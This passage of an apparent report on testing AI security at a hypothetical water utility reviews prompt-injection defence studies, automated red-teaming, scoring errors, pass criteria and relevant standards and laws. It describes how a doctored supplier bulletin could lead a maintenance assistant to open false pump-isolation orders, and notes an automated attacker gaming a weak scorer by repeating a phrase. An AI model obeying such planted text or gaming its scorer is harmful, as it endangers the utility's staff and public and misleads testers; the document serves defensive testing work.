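| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed in every scenario, even without a defence. An assessor who relied on it would have passed all eight configurations and learned nothing about which defences helped. Some did help against the adaptive search, but none came close to stopping it. The Protect AI figures exclude some scenarios, so its 81% does not mean it weakened the model. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. When the search succeeded, it typically needed between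 13 and 110 attempts, which is a small number for software.

These rates do not predict how often real attacks would succeed. Against the filters, the search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. Someone who emails a bulletin to Eastmere would not see that score. The researchers tested whether a defence could withstand a well-equipped attacker at all, and deliberately did not measure how hard it was to break. Their main result for a baseline is that a low success rate under fixed attacks is very weak evidence of security.

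### Newer defences and stronger attackers

Studies from 2026 also mostly found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though some of the gaps are smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on another the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *PIArena* (2026), a testing platform, found that adaptive attacks did significantly better against nearly all the defences it covered.

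Results are more encouraging for defences outside the model. Nasr and colleagues did not test one group of these, which includes CaMeL, where the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. A hostile document can't change that plan, so the attack would have failed automatically in most of their scenarios. They objected that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

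*AutoDojo* (2026) later tested CaMeL and a related defence, DRIFT. Both held fixed attacks to single-digit success rates. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the low success rates against DRIFT, from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini, from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Both defences also made the systems less useful. That loss might be acceptable for Eastmere's assistant, whose work is fairly predictable. When a technician asks about a noisy bearing, the plan only needs to include searching the manuals and answering, not opening a work order.

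Ordinary code can also be an effective safeguard. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was application code that checked each answer before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result applies only to leaks through the answer. A filter on answers would not stop the assistant from opening a false work order, so the maintenance system needs its own check for that.

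Models have become better at resisting attacks, but attackers have also improved. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for less than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public contest. In their own scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted only 10% of the time against the strongest attacker at full budget, and the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted 1% of the time. The attacker's goal was a random, mostly harmless action, which a model may have less reason to refuse than an obviously dangerous one. The test is still relevant to Eastmere because an order to isolate a pump also looks routine.

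An adaptive test can fail to find a weakness because the attacking tool does not work. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training models against injection, reports such a case. The adaptive tool scored zero on most of the defended models from the start, so it had no signal to improve from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Eastmere's testers could first run their tool against a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant. If the tool fails there too, its failure against the real assistant is not evidence that the assistant is robust.

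### People and software as testers

In 2025, people as a group still attacked more successfully than automated search. Nasr and colleagues compared the results of a contest with more than 500 participants with those of their automated search on 29 shared scenarios. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares many people with a single run of the search. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

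By July 2026, software could match human attackers on this kind of task. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red substantially outperformed the human participants. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched them with a single attempt. The researchers caution that people may still think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

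This suggests that Eastmere should use software to try thousands of variants of a hostile bulletin, and have people who know the utility decide what the bulletin should achieve, since an experienced technician will know which false order would look most normal on a Friday afternoon. People should also try some attacks themselves, especially those that involve staff or several systems.

Eastmere's testers will probably not have the best attack tools. According to Kurakin and colleagues, most researchers do not release their adaptive attack tools because others could misuse them. The only public tool they could run broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences on. A version of their own tool, using an open model as the attacker, broke 6 within 25 attempts. The test report should therefore name the attack tool and the model behind it, so readers can judge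 how hard the test was.

A developer's tests of its own model need the same scrutiny. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and then measured a success rate below 4% when GPT-Red attacked it. The researchers tested the model on scenarios they had kept out of training, but they used the same attacker. Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 with different attacks, which succeeded much more often.

### Errors in scoring

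Thousands of attempts are too many for people to judge, so testers use automated scorers. A simple scorer checks for an event, such as a new record in a database. When the outcome is text, testers often use another language model to judge it, and that model can make mistakes or be fooled.

An automated attacker will exploit a weak scorer. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, so the score was little evidence of whether the defence worked. For this reason, the researchers manually checked all the attacks they reported. The automatic check in their contest also failed sometimes, and human judges ruled on appeals. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on attacks written by people, the scorer recorded one success, but human inspection showed that the attack had failed.

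Scoring errors matter more when successful attacks are rare. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1% and the scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless outcomes. In 3,000 trials, it would report about 33 successes, only three of them real. Missed successes are harder to notice. If a scorer misses one success in five, finding none in 300 trials puts the upper bound on the true success rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%. Testers should review every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures.

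A scorer can also measure the wrong thing even when it works as designed. Dziemian and colleagues usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these met the other criteria, so the published rate is 8.5%. At Eastmere, a false work order may do harm even if the assistant mentions it, so the testers should count actions and concealment separately.

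Kurakin and colleagues required an almost exact match with the attacker's intended action. If a test at Eastmere used this rule and the attacker wanted to isolate pump 6, an order to isolate pump 7 would count as resistance, even though either order takes a healthy pump out of service.

### Fixing and retesting

A retest should include the original attacks, but passing them proves little because the developer may have trained the model on those texts. Such training can carry over poorly to new attacks, as the results for MetaSecAlign show. The testers should therefore keep some successful attacks secret from the people who make the fix. For one of their tests, Wallace and colleagues similarly trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation.

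The adaptive attacker should also start over against the repaired system, with at least as many attempts as before, because the fix may only have moved the weakness to a place where nobody has looked. The testers then repeat the ordinary tasks.

If the fix is a rule in the maintenance system against unapproved isolation orders, the testers submit such orders directly. They also look for ways around the rule, such as an order type it does not cover.

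### What a pass should state

A high refusal rate is the wrong criterion for a pass. An assistant can refuse 99% of hostile instructions and still open one false order that a technician carries out. Or it can follow many of them without causing harm because the maintenance system rejects the orders. Eastmere's definition should therefore be about the harm, and should state the attacker and the conditions. For the assistant, it could read as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

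- The attacker can add one supplier document and knows how the safeguards work. In each of 20 scenarios, the attacker has 300 attempts and can adapt each one to the results of the last.
- No unapproved isolation order reaches a technician, and no planted marker reaches the testers' server.
- The maintenance system rejects every unapproved isolation order that testers submit directly from the assistant's account.
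- The assistant answers at least 90% of a fixed set of ordinary questions correctly.

If none of the 6,000 attempts succeeds, it is safer to treat the 20 scenarios as the independent trials, because the attempts within a scenario build on one another. The upper bound on the success rate is then about 14%, so the same attacker might still succeed in one of every seven similar scenarios. Treating every attempt as independent would give a misleading upper bound of 0.05%. The 14% bound still assumes that the 20 scenarios are a fair sample of the ones Eastmere might face.

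The direct check on the maintenance system provides stronger evidence, but the pass then depends on the rule that the assistant can't open isolation orders without approval. The pass lapses if Eastmere later removes that rule. The report should include poor results for the model alone even when the system passes, because they show managers what would happen if the rule failed.

The anomaly detector has no approval step, but Eastmere can protect a pump with a temperature switch that works without the detector or the network. The testers would hide an overheating bearing from the detector on the test rig and check whether the switch still stops the pump. If it does, the system passes for that harm, even though the detector failed. The switch would not help with a changed chlorine dose, so that harm needs its own safeguard and test.

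## What do published standards and government guidance ask operators to test?

Eastmere Water chose its own attacks and wrote its own definition of a pass. An outside assessor would want to compare both with a published text. Several now cover AI security: a European standard, three NIST projects, and guidance from national cybersecurity agencies. All are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. Most tell organisations to test AI systems but give little detail about which attacks to try. The European standard and NIST's most detailed draft also leave the organisation to decide how hard to attack the system and what result is good enough.

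### A requirement to test before deployment

ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets the plainest requirement. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. Under each principle, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone claiming to meet the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation.

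ETSI assigns the provisions to roles. A developer creates or adapts a model, and a system operator deploys it. Eastmere is the system operator for all three of its models and also the developer of the demand forecaster, which its engineers built. The forecaster is in scope because ETSI's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce forecasts.

| Role | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make sure that every model or system it releases has been through testing in a "security assessment process" | Share the findings with system operators; check whether outputs let users reverse-engineer the model or its training data, or give users "unintended influence over the system"; test again after a major update |
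| System operator | "conduct testing prior to the system being deployed", with the developer's support | |
| Both | Re-run evaluations on released models that they plan to use | Use independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system |

ETSI requires system operators to do "testing" but doesn't specify security testing. Eastmere could ask the assistant 200 maintenance questions, count the correct answers and argue that it had complied. An assessor could object that another provision requires developers and system operators to design their systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines as specially crafted inputs meant to cause errors. This is hard to show without attacking the system. But no current language model withstands every attack, and ETSI accepts that AI systems will carry higher risk even with controls in place. Two assessors could therefore reach different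 verdicts on the same test report, though they would rarely disagree about default passwords.

ETSI has two companion documents, one on assessing whether a system conforms to the standard and one with implementation examples. Assessors can consult them for more detail, but the standard lists both as helpful but not needed for conformity.

The standard requires a developer that identifies a threat it cannot resolve to tell the system operator, which must then tell the end-users. The assistant's supplier would therefore have to tell Eastmere that prompt injection remains possible, and Eastmere would have to warn its technicians. But the standard only recommends that the developer share its test findings. A supplier could confirm that it had tested the detector, keep the results to itself and still meet the standard, so Eastmere would need a contract that gives it access to the results.

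The standard grew out of a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI that the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI issued its version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December. Its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it, but this deadline does not oblige a utility to do anything.

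### How much priority NIST gives to testing

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes for a security programme, such as finding and recording the vulnerabilities in an organisation's equipment. A profile adapts the list to a sector or technology. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) drafted one for AI, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*.

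The draft rates each outcome three times: for securing AI systems, for using AI in cyber defence, and for resisting attackers who use AI. Outcomes rated 1 are high priority, and organisations should address them first with the resources they have. Outcomes rated 2 are moderate priority and come next. Outcomes rated 3 are "foundational", which the draft distinguishes from low priority because they are generally important but may be less urgent. The table shows the ratings most relevant to testing.

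| Outcome | Securing AI systems | Resisting attackers who use AI | Advice on securing AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.RA-01: find and record vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | AI brings new classes of vulnerability, such as adversarial input |
| ID.RA-07: manage changes and assess their risk | 2 | 1 | Even small changes may bring risks that nobody can foresee |
| ID.IM-01: learn from evaluations | 2 | 2 | Accuracy often does not show whether a model performs well enough |
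| ID.IM-02: learn from security tests and exercises | 3 | 2 | Standard cybersecurity practices apply |
| ID.RA-10: assess critical suppliers before buying | 3 | 2 | Standard cybersecurity practices apply |

It is odd to give the highest priority to finding new AI vulnerabilities and the lowest to learning from security tests, because most model weaknesses are on no public list and testing is one of the main ways to find them. The entry for ID.IM-02 also includes a general note that organisations should draw improvements from AI red teaming and from coordinated tests with suppliers of models and data. That note recommends a practice specific to AI, but the advice on securing AI systems implies that nothing specific to AI is needed.

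A more charitable reading is that ID.IM-02 covers what an organisation does with test results, and Eastmere's usual procedure for following up on a penetration test may work just as well for a test of the assistant. The search for weaknesses would then belong under ID.RA-01, which has top priority. But the AI advice there is to identify, track and record vulnerabilities, and it does not mention attack tests. Eastmere could list "prompt injection" in its risk register without ever measuring how often the assistant follows a doctored bulletin.

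The result is stranger because tests in the third area have a higher rating. Megas and colleagues explain the higher rating by suggesting that AI-assisted penetration testing could help defenders keep up with attackers who use AI. If Eastmere followed the ratings, it would prioritize testing its network with AI over testing its own AI models.

The entry for ID.IM-02 points to CA-8, the penetration testing control in SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls. But CA-8 is one of 40 controls the entry lists, half of them about general policies and procedures, and the list doesn't show which ones matter most for AI.

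### What the reviewers said

NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments in all. According to NIST, participants described testing AI systems as a common challenge and discussed performance metrics, certification and benchmarks that might help. They asked for use cases, such as OT security, and for more examples of AI agents. They also asked NIST not to make the guidelines too specific, because the technology changes quickly. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) again lists both the profile's stability over time and specific, risk-based guidance among the main themes.

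NIST can probably satisfy both requests for testing with a profile that describes the route an injection takes and leaves the choice of text to the testers. A particular injection text goes out of date within months, but the route from a supplier's document to a work order will exist for as long as Eastmere uses the assistant that way.

Many reviewers found the priority scale unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, offers four options: keep the three levels but define them better, add a fourth level, replace the scale, or drop it. NIST prefers to drop it because priorities differ between sectors, may conflict with those in other profiles, and could soon be out of date. A low rating could also make it harder for an organisation to justify spending on something it considers critical.

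The last argument applies to testing because Eastmere's security manager will find it harder to get money for a test of the assistant if ID.IM-02 has a 3. But dropping the scale would also remove the 1 next to ID.RA-01, which the manager could have cited in the same request.

NIST's option for replacing the scale would rate whether AI changes each practice minimally, significantly or substantially. This would be more useful for testing than the old scale or no scale. Attack testing would rate much higher than encrypting stored model parameters, which NIST gives as an example of a practice that AI does not change.

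Reviewers also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Some pointed out that standard practice in regulated sectors may include safety and quality rules. Others said the phrase can obscure what is different about AI. NIST now prefers "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". That is clearer, but in the entry for ID.IM-02 it would contradict the advice, which mentions AI red teaming, so NIST would have to change either the note or the advice.

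### From outcomes to controls

A profile describes outcomes, and organisations still have to choose the controls that achieve them. To help, NIST is preparing overlays that adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can change a control's wording, add guidance or fill in a value such as how often to scan. NIST plans overlays for five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers.

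The most detailed text so far is the outline for predictive AI that NIST published in January 2026. One of its two example systems analyses sensor data, predicts equipment failures and opens work orders automatically. This resembles Eastmere's detector, except that the detector only raises alarms. The other example screens job applicants' CVs. NIST chooses controls by taking each attack on its own list of attacks on AI and looking for controls that address it. It assumes that the organisation already has the SP 800-53 moderate baseline in place.

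The outline works through 11 controls as examples. These five are the most relevant to testing:

| Control | What the outline adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
| CM-4, impact analysis | Study how a change affects the model's behaviour, since minor changes can alter it significantly |
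| SA-11(2), threat modelling by developers | Keep track of threats to the model, its data and the tools used to build it |
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | Set measures that can include resilience to known attacks, and do not deploy a model that falls short |
| SC-7(10), preventing data theft | Test whether an attacker can insert data that helps to extract the training data |

SA-15(1) comes closest to setting a pass mark. NIST leaves the measure and the threshold to the organisation, so Eastmere could require the detector to catch a certain share of hidden faults when an attacker controls one controller's sensors. But the reference to known attacks could lead Eastmere to test only with fixed attacks.

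SC-7(10) is the only one of the 11 whose guidance describes an attack test. The test covers theft of training data, which Eastmere ranked last among the attacks on its detector and forecaster. NIST says the frequency of such tests may depend on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is, so Eastmere could justify testing rarely.

Each control also lists NIST's reference numbers for the attacks it addresses. Four of the 11 controls, including threat modelling and quality metrics, list evasion, Eastmere's main concern. RA-5 lists only two kinds of poisoning. An organisation that followed these references would model the threat of evasion and set a measure for it, but might not look for it when scanning.

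The worked examples do not include penetration testing. NIST lists the penetration testing control, CA-8, and a similar control for developers, SA-11(5), among almost 50 further controls that it may add, but it has not yet written AI guidance for them. The moderate baseline does not contain CA-8 either, so if NIST leaves it out of the final overlay, an organisation could apply both the baseline and the overlay without commissioning a penetration test.

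Language models need their own overlay, as another of NIST's examples shows. Under SI-3(8), NIST suggests checking a predictive model's input for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. This is reasonable for Eastmere's detector, which should receive only numbers, but it would not protect the assistant, because a hostile passage can look just like ordinary maintenance advice.

### Testing again after a change

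ETSI and NIST both recognise that test results can become outdated, but they differ in how they describe when to test again. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security testing. NIST's overlay outline calls for new scans after "significant" changes. Neither defines how large a change has to be to qualify.

Megas and colleagues give a reason to doubt such thresholds. Under ID.RA-07, they warn that it can be difficult or impossible to predict a change's effect without making the change and testing the result. It may therefore be impossible to know in advance whether an update is minor. For example, the supplier of Eastmere's detector might adjust one alarm threshold to reduce false alarms and call the update minor, even though it makes a concealed fault much easier to miss.

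Eastmere also has to know when something has changed. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to keep version records of the hardware, software, settings and training data. Eastmere can do this for its own forecaster, but for the hosted assistant it depends on the supplier. ETSI recommends that developers help system operators evaluate changes, for example by offering preview access or keeping separate versions of the interface to the model. Either would let Eastmere run its attack tests on the new version before technicians use it. This is only a recommendation, so a supplier can meet every requirement in the standard and still replace the model before Eastmere has tested the new version.

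### Guidance for plants and for agents

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners is the only finished document covered here that was written specifically for AI in OT. Its testing section describes the stages of testing, from a crude simulation to production, but lists no attacks to try at any of them. Red teaming appears elsewhere, in an example about monitoring. Eastmere can therefore learn from the guidance where to test the detector, but not that the tester should falsify one controller's readings. The agencies also report a lack of AI standards made for OT, which helps explain why their guidance has little to refer to.

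NIST has started work on a profile that could fill the gap. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced it in April for all critical infrastructure sectors. The profile builds on NIST's AI risk framework, whereas the Cyber AI Profile builds on the Cybersecurity Framework. Sheh and Stanley want to align the new profile with existing guidance and agree on common definitions.

One of Sheh and Stanley's examples is a plant monitoring system that can resist adversarial input. Staff monitor it for conditions outside those in which it was verified. This is a good description of what Eastmere wants from its detector. Sheh and Stanley also say the profile's aims include rigorous testing, as well as adversarial robustness at every stage of a system's life. They want operators to be able to turn such needs into requirements that developers and suppliers can act on. But the note is a short invitation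 to take part in the work and contains no tests.

The note also describes deterministic behaviour (the same output for the same input) as a strict need of critical infrastructure. Eastmere's detector already behaves this way, though an attacker can still evade it. The assistant usually doesn't, so Eastmere would have to meet the requirement through the software around the assistant, such as a rule that always rejects unapproved isolation orders. Deterministic behaviour makes failures easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show that the system resists attack.

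The United States and four allies issued guidance on AI agents in spring 2026. Eastmere's check of each permission already deals with two of the risks in the guidance, privilege compromise and scope creep. Testers could check for a third, identity spoofing, by submitting an order under a false identity. These checks would not show whether a hostile document can get the assistant to misuse its legitimate permissions.

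Under CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, Eastmere could ask the outside experts who test its defences to test its models too. But none of the goals covers AI, so testers who specialise in networks may not think to include the models. The next edition will appear in 2027 or 2028 if CISA keeps to its revision schedule.

### What is finished and what is still a draft

| Text | Status | Main audience |
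|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final, December 2025 | Developers and system operators |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Final, December 2025 | Operators of OT |
| CISA's performance goals | Final, 2025 | All critical infrastructure |
| Allied guidance on agents | Final, spring 2026 | Organisations adopting AI agents |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025; comments under review | Any organisation that uses or develops AI |
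| NIST's AI overlays | Outline of one overlay, January 2026 | Organisations that use SP 800-53 |
| NIST's critical infrastructure profile | Concept note, April 2026 | Operators and their suppliers |

NIST's drafts are a useful guide to its thinking, but Eastmere should not write them into a contract as settled requirements. NIST planned to release the first overlay for public comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. But the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing newer than the January outline. The overlay for agents, which Eastmere needs for its assistant, is planned last.

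An executive order of 29 September 2026 instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST therefore renamed the overlay project, and the profile's page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. "Predictive SI" covers the same maintenance models as before, so the new name does not mean that the overlays are about more powerful systems. Documents published earlier keep their old wording, so anyone looking for NIST's guidance now has to search for both terms, and a contract that refers to it should give the document number.

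### Which attacks the texts cover

The next table compares the three most detailed texts with the minimum Eastmere chose for itself. For the Cyber AI Profile, it covers the entries on risk assessment, where the draft deals with vulnerabilities and threats. The table omits the joint guidance on OT because its section on testing names no attacks.

| Attack | ETSI standard | Draft Cyber AI Profile, risk assessment | Overlay outline for predictive AI | Eastmere's minimum |
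|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | System shall withstand adversarial attacks; no specific test | Named as a vulnerability to find | Metrics and monitoring; no specific test | Test |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Named for threat modelling; no specific test | Poisoning named as a threat | Scanning and monitoring; no specific test | Compare old and new models; verify updates |
| Model extraction | Developers should check outputs | Not named | Test for data theft | Leave out |
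| Inference about training data | Developers should check outputs | Data leakage named as a threat | Test for data theft | Leave out |
| Prompt injection | Named in the introduction; partly covered by the check for unintended influence | Named as a technique to follow in research | Outside its scope | Test |
| Misuse of an agent's permissions | Permissions shall be limited to what the system needs; no specific test | Manipulation into running code named as a threat | Least privilege; no specific test | Check each permission |
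| Exhausting capacity | Not named | Not named | Monitoring; no specific test | Check the limits |

The three texts are most specific about tests for the two attacks that Eastmere left out. Those tests may well deserve the attention at a hospital or a company that sells access to its model. A water utility has more reason to test whether an intruder can hide a failing pump from the detector, but none of the texts describes such a test.

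The gap is widest for indirect prompt injection, the most serious threat to the assistant. ETSI's closest provision is the check for unintended influence, but it concerns influence by system operators and end-users, and someone who sends Eastmere a doctored bulletin is neither. An assessor could follow that provision closely and test everything a technician might type into the assistant without ever giving it a hostile document.

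## Where does the law already require such tests?

Few laws that bind operators of essential services mention attacks on AI models. Some require operators to manage security risks in general, and others require them to test their systems without specifying whether that includes models. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions attacks on models, but it covers only certain systems and places the main duty on their developers. A water utility in the EU, the United States or the UK is therefore unlikely to have an explicit duty to test its own models by attacking them.

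### General security duties

NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022) is the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services. It covers drinking water and applies to operators through national laws, so details differ between countries. Article 21, reproduced in Eduverse's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the network and information systems that operators use to provide their services. If Eastmere were in the EU, it would struggle to argue that its three models are not part of such systems.

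Among the minimum measures the article also lists, the closest to a testing duty is point (f) of *Article 21*, which requires policies and procedures to assess whether the security measures work. If Eastmere tells its regulator that a filter protects the assistant from hostile bulletins, it needs some way to assess the filter. The obvious way is to send it hostile bulletins, but Eastmere could instead say that it reviews the filter's settings every year, and nothing in the article clearly rules that out.

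The rules for digital suppliers are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) requires cloud providers, data centres and managed service providers, among others, to decide from a risk assessment which security tests they need and how often to run them. They must follow a documented method, record the results and act on critical findings. The regulation probably binds the company that hosts Eastmere's assistant, but it does not bind water utilities.

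Even so, the host could comply without testing for prompt injection. The regulation's introduction lists penetration tests, vulnerability scans and audits as options, and none of its testing provisions mentions AI models. If the host found that the assistant follows hostile bulletins, the rule on critical findings would suit the problem quite well, because it requires mitigating actions rather than a complete repair. The host could comply by restricting the work-order tool.

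The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 impose a similar general duty. Regulators check operators against the Cyber Assessment Framework, a list of security outcomes published by the NCSC. Version 4.0, from August 2025, covers AI-related risks in more detail than earlier versions. To reach the highest level for managing vulnerabilities, an operator must test its systems regularly and confirm the results with outside testers. A regulator could reasonably expect this testing to include a model that supports the water supply, but none of the framework's outcomes is specifically about attacking models.

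The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the 2018 regulations. As introduced, the bill would cover managed service providers and large data centres, and would let regulators designate critical suppliers. That could bring the supplier of Eastmere's control-room software under direct supervision. That version contained no duty to test AI models, though it would let ministers add security requirements later. Parliament may have amended the bill since, so operators should check the latest text.

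### Testing duties that may reach a model

EU financial firms have the most demanding testing duty. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires all but the smallest firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Authorities also select some firms, mainly large or systemically important ones, for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers study which attackers the firm is likely to face and then imitate them against live systems.

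The selected firms must run a threat-led test at least every three years, although their authority can change the interval. The test covers several or all of the firm's critical or important functions, including outsourced systems. The firm proposes the scope and the authority approves it. Detailed rules from 2025 require the attack phase to last at least 12 weeks.

Any system that supports a critical function is in scope under DORA, including an AI system, although DORA does not mention evasion or prompt injection. For example, a bank might use a model to block fraudulent payments. If payments are a critical function, the bank has to count the model among the systems that support them. The testers might then try to design fraudulent payments that the model accepts.

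The testers might also ignore the model. They choose their scenarios from intelligence about real attackers, and if those attackers mostly steal staff passwords, the testers will probably do the same. They could reach the payment system that way and complete a valid test without sending the model any misleading payments. An authority that wanted the model attacked would have to say so when it approved the scope.

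A live test also gives little evidence of how often a model fails. If the testers send 20 misleading payments and the model blocks them all, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is still about 14%, as with Eastmere's 20 scenarios. Sending thousands of such payments through a live bank would be hard to justify. The three-year interval is also long for a model, because a bank that retrains monthly will have replaced its model 36 times before the next test. The yearly tests suit models better because the bank can run them outside production.

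### Electricity and water in the United States

The best-known binding baseline in the United States covers the bulk power system, meaning large generators and high-voltage transmission. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and federal regulators approve them. One standard, CIP-010, addresses configuration changes and vulnerability assessments. Its fourth version requires power companies to assess their medium- and high-impact systems at least every 15 months, which they may do on paper. High-impact systems also need an active assessment, with real scans or tests, at least every 36 months where technically feasible.

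Whether CIP-010 covers a model depends mainly on how quickly a failure would affect the grid. NERC counts a device, including its software and data, as a covered asset if losing or misusing the device would affect the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. A detector that control-room staff rely on to prevent an overload could meet this definition. A forecaster that plans tomorrow's generation probably would not, even though Chen and colleagues' simulated attack on such forecasts led to power cuts.

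Even if the detector is in scope, the power company doesn't have to attack it. NERC's guidance describes a vulnerability assessment as finding the devices on a network, checking their open ports and services, and reviewing known weaknesses. An assessor could do all of this on the server that runs the detector without feeding the detector a false sensor reading. Retraining could also go unnoticed, because the configuration record that CIP-010 requires lists operating systems, installed software, open ports and security patches, but not model parameters.

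NERC's standards do not cover water utilities. If Eastmere were in the United States, America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 would require it to assess its risks and resilience, including the security of its computer and automated systems, every five years. The assessment could cover the three models, but the law would not require Eastmere to test them.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Harrigan and Whitesides introduced on 22 October 2026, would not change this. It would direct NIST to develop voluntary standards with AI companies and infrastructure operators, MeriTalk reports. Some would cover the use of AI to defend infrastructure, and others distillation attacks, which extract a model's capabilities by querying it. The bill mainly aims to protect AI companies' models from foreign competitors, but extraction came near the bottom of Eastmere's ranking. The bill went to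 the House science committee.

Courts could consider testing even where no statute requires it. The panellists at the conference session covered by TechTarget said that a documented testing programme can help show that a business took reasonable precautions. One of them, Kip Boyle, the founder of a consulting firm, warned that test records could be disclosed in a lawsuit, and that a finding the business chose not to fix could be damaging. Eastmere should therefore take legal advice before it commissions a test, and should record why it accepted any remaining risk. The panellists also predicted that testing will become a legal standard, but some of them sell legal and testing services, so their prediction deserves some caution.

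### A proposal from India

India's financial regulators already set detailed security rules. Tyagi and Chandola (2026) explain in *The new rules of cybersecurity* that the securities regulator, Sebi, scores firms on 23 weighted parameters. Tyagi, a former Sebi chairman, and Chandola want regulators in critical sectors to go further and require assessments of AI systems before deployment and after significant updates. The assessments would cover the model, its connected applications, its credentials and an agent's permissions, and would include tests for unauthorised actions.

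This is closer to what Eastmere needs for its assistant than any of the binding rules above, because a false work order is an unauthorised action. But it is an opinion article, not a regulator's plan. It also leaves open what counts as a significant update, which neither ETSI nor NIST has answered.

### The AI Act names the attacks

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It names poisoning of training data or models, evasion, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, but a hostile bulletin fits its description of an input designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

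The duty falls on the provider, which is generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider must assess whether the system complies, declare that it does and register it in an EU database. The deployer, which uses the system, must mainly manage the risks of its use, for example by assigning competent people to oversee it. For most high-risk uses in infrastructure, the provider may do the assessment itself. The supplier of Eastmere's detector could therefore be the only party that judges whether the detector resists evasion.

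Article 15 describes a result but does not prescribe an attack test. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. Together, the two articles make it hard for a provider to defend a test report with no attacks in it. But the provider chooses the attacks and the threshold, so it could test a detector only with replayed readings from one controller. Erba and colleagues' WADI detector withstood that attack fairly well but failed against a better one.

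### When AI in infrastructure is high-risk

The list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes AI systems intended as "safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure, as the text in SpringLex (2024) shows. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this list in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out the conditions:

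- The system is intended to be a safety component.
- It is used in managing and operating one of the listed services.
- A government has designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

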